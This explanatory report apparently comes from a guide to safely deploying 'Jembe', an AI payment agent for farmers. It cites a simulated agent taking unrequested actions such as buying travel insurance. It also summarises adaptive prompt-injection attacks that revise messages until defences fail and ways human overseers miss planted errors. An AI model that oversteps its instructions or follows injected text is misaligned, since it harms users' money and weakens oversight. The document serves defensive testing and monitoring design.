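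Each group also needs its own tests. Three languages on three channels make nine groups, so 300 tests per group add up to 2,700. But there could still be up to a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that at least one of the nine bounds is too low. To be 95% confident in all nine together, the testers need about 517 clean tests per group, or 4,653 in total.

These figures depend on conditions that are easy to violate. The tests must be independent, and three hundred rewordings of "pay Tumaini 1500" are not, because one weakness could affect them all. The tests must also resemble real use, including misspellings, noisy calls and half-finished requests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies agents that work in several steps, warns that such bounds rest on assumptions the tests don't check. A new version of the language model needs new tests, since the old results describe a different system.

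Testers also have to fix the number of tests in advance, because the ordinary bound doesn't hold if they check the results after each test and stop when they like them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that permits constant checking. The method keeps a running upper bound on the chance that the next case will reveal a previously unseen failure, and testers can stop when that bound falls below a chosen level.

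### Attackers who adapt

The bound applies to cases drawn at random, but an attacker searches for one that works. Suppose one message in a million fools Jembe. Thirty thousand random tests would have a 97% chance of missing it, and the testers would correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A thief who found the message could send it to every farmer and succeed each time.

Research on prompt injection shows that testing against a fixed list of attacks can be misleading. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences stopped most fixed attacks, but success rates rose to as much as 50% when attackers could see the results and revise their messages. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so 50% is not a typical rate. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks automatically, also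 got past most of the defences that had stopped fixed attacks.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker rewrote its messages over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. These results are a good reason to test Jembe's fixed rules first, though the experiment concerned secrets, not payments. The attempts were not random draws, so the 0.02% bound on the leak rate given by the rule of three would be meaningless.

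After testing with the fixed list, Jembe's company should give skilled testers the system's design and a few weeks to steal practice money. They should try every route described earlier, including overlapping speech on a real call. The company should report the best attack and how long it took to find. It should then add each successful message to the fixed list, which is useful for checking that old faults have not returned.

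### A user test with planted errors

The earlier calculations assumed that farmers catch 80% of wrong payments. Older evidence from online banking suggests that the figure depends on the type of error. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports an experiment with payment details sent by SMS. When half the digits of the account number had changed, 21% of users failed to notice. When only one digit in eight had changed, 61% of the attacks succeeded.

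AI agents do not seem to make checking easier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of them unrequested. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones, such as buying travel insurance. Those who set rules in advance allowed 60%, mostly because they chose "ask me" as the rule and then approved the action when asked.

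People's own reports of how well they checked an agent's work can't replace measuring it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted hidden errors in a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants fixed 28 out of 71, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that a clearer display of an agent's work made people faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

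For Jembe, the company could recruit 60 farmers and give each one 20 practice orders. Nineteen confirmations would be correct, and one would name the wrong payee. The test would run as follows:

1. A researcher reads the consent form aloud in the farmer's language. It says that no real money will move, that the session is recorded, that the researcher will explain some details only at the end, and that the farmer can leave at any time with full pay.
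2. The farmer receives a borrowed phone, a practice account and a practice PIN, so that nobody learns the real one.
3. The wrong payee appears at a random point after the fifth order, once the farmer has settled into a routine.
4. After the last order, the researcher asks whom the farmer paid, how much, and how to stop Jembe.
5. In the debriefing, the researcher reveals the planted error, explains that many people miss it, and lets the farmer practise refusing the same prompt. The farmer can then withdraw the recording.

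The form should not ask people to look for mistakes, because the test would then measure how well they can check rather than whether they normally do. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, for example, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues required participants to check altered ballots, and the participants judged 99.8% of 1,440 contests correctly.

One error per person is enough for a session, because finding an error makes people more alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (from just six people) when a correct task came in between. One error in 20 is more than real users should see, so the test may overstate their vigilance. Practice money could make the test understate it, since nobody stands to lose anything.

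If 12 of the 60 farmers approve the wrong payee, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 32%. If four of 20 farmers who cannot read did the same, the estimate would still be 20%, but the interval would be 8% to 42%. Testing 100 such farmers would narrow it to 13% to 29% if the error rate stayed the same. The correct orders are useful too, because they show how often farmers refuse a payment they wanted.

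Yan obtained informed consent and used no real accounts, but had no access to an ethics board. A company that tests its service with people who cannot read, or who depend on others for their phones, should arrange an independent review and hold each session in private.

### Release and staff review

Testing cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, nobody can list all the sequences of actions it could take. People therefore have to supervise the agent in use.

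Jembe could begin with 500 small payments a week, all to saved shops and confirmed by PIN. At three minutes each, staff could review every payment in 25 hours a week. Six weeks without a wrong payment would provide 3,000 real cases and an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of wrong payments, if the pilot's farmers resemble later users. The company could then raise the limits in steps.

At 100,000 payments a week, the same staff time covers only 0.5%:

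- Payments to review: 100,000 × 0.005 = 500
- Time needed: 500 × 3 minutes = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours

Staff can find more mistakes if most of the payments they review are ones that triggered an alert. If 1% of 100,000 payments were wrong, a random sample of 500 would contain about 5 of the 1,000 mistakes. If staff instead reviewed 400 payments that triggered an alert, of which 20% were wrong, and 100 chosen at random, they would find about 81. The random 100 are still necessary because they can reveal mistakes that the alerts miss.

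The company can set alerts using simple counts of payments just below a limit, repeated orders, and prompts that farmers cancel. The most valuable alert may be for many farmers suddenly paying the same new till, since each payment could look normal by itself. Reviewers should work in a language they read or speak fluently, and compare the farmer's original words with the frozen request and the ledger. The company can also add known errors to their queue to check whether they are still paying attention.

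Twenty-five hours of working time is not enough to keep a reviewer on duty day and night, which takes 168 hours a week. Without that cover, flagged payments may have to wait until morning.

Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems that differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its cases and the other 39.2%. At Jembe's volume, those rates would mean 1,480 or 1,960 hours of review a week. Those tasks were not seed payments, but a builder should compare the review time that different models require before choosing one.

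### When to lower the limits or stop

Even good alerts would leave most mistakes unreviewed in this example, and mobile money staff already rely heavily on customer complaints to detect fraud. The complaint line therefore needs staff who between them speak every language Jembe offers. If no Luo speaker complains, the company should place test calls to check whether Luo speakers can get through.

The company should set its thresholds before release, when no one is under pressure to explain away bad results. Suppose the service handles 100,000 payments a week, and the company accepts 10 wrong ones and expects four in ten victims to complain. That gives an average of four valid complaints a week. If complaints arrive independently, a week with nine or more would occur by chance about once a year, and a week with twelve or more about once in 20 years.

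| What happens in one week | Response |
|---|---|
| Nine valid complaints | Halve the limits and require a PIN for every payment |
| Two valid complaints from a group that makes 5% of payments | Do the same for that group |
| Twelve valid complaints | Stop all payments by the agent |
| One payment that breaks a fixed rule | Stop all payments by the agent |
| One injected instruction that moves money | Stop all payments by the agent |

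The small group needs its own threshold because it is expected to produce only 0.2 complaints a week, so two in a week would be about as unusual as nine from all users. A single broken rule justifies a stop because the payment software should refuse every request that breaks a rule, and the same fault could affect every account.

A conventional program at the provider should apply these thresholds, and the manager on duty should be free to act sooner. Jembe's company loses income during a stop, so it should not be able to cancel one alone. Before payments resume, the two companies should find the cause, add the case to the fixed tests, rerun all the tests and return to the pilot's limits. In the meantime, Jembe can answer questions, and farmers can pay for seed through the provider's own menu.
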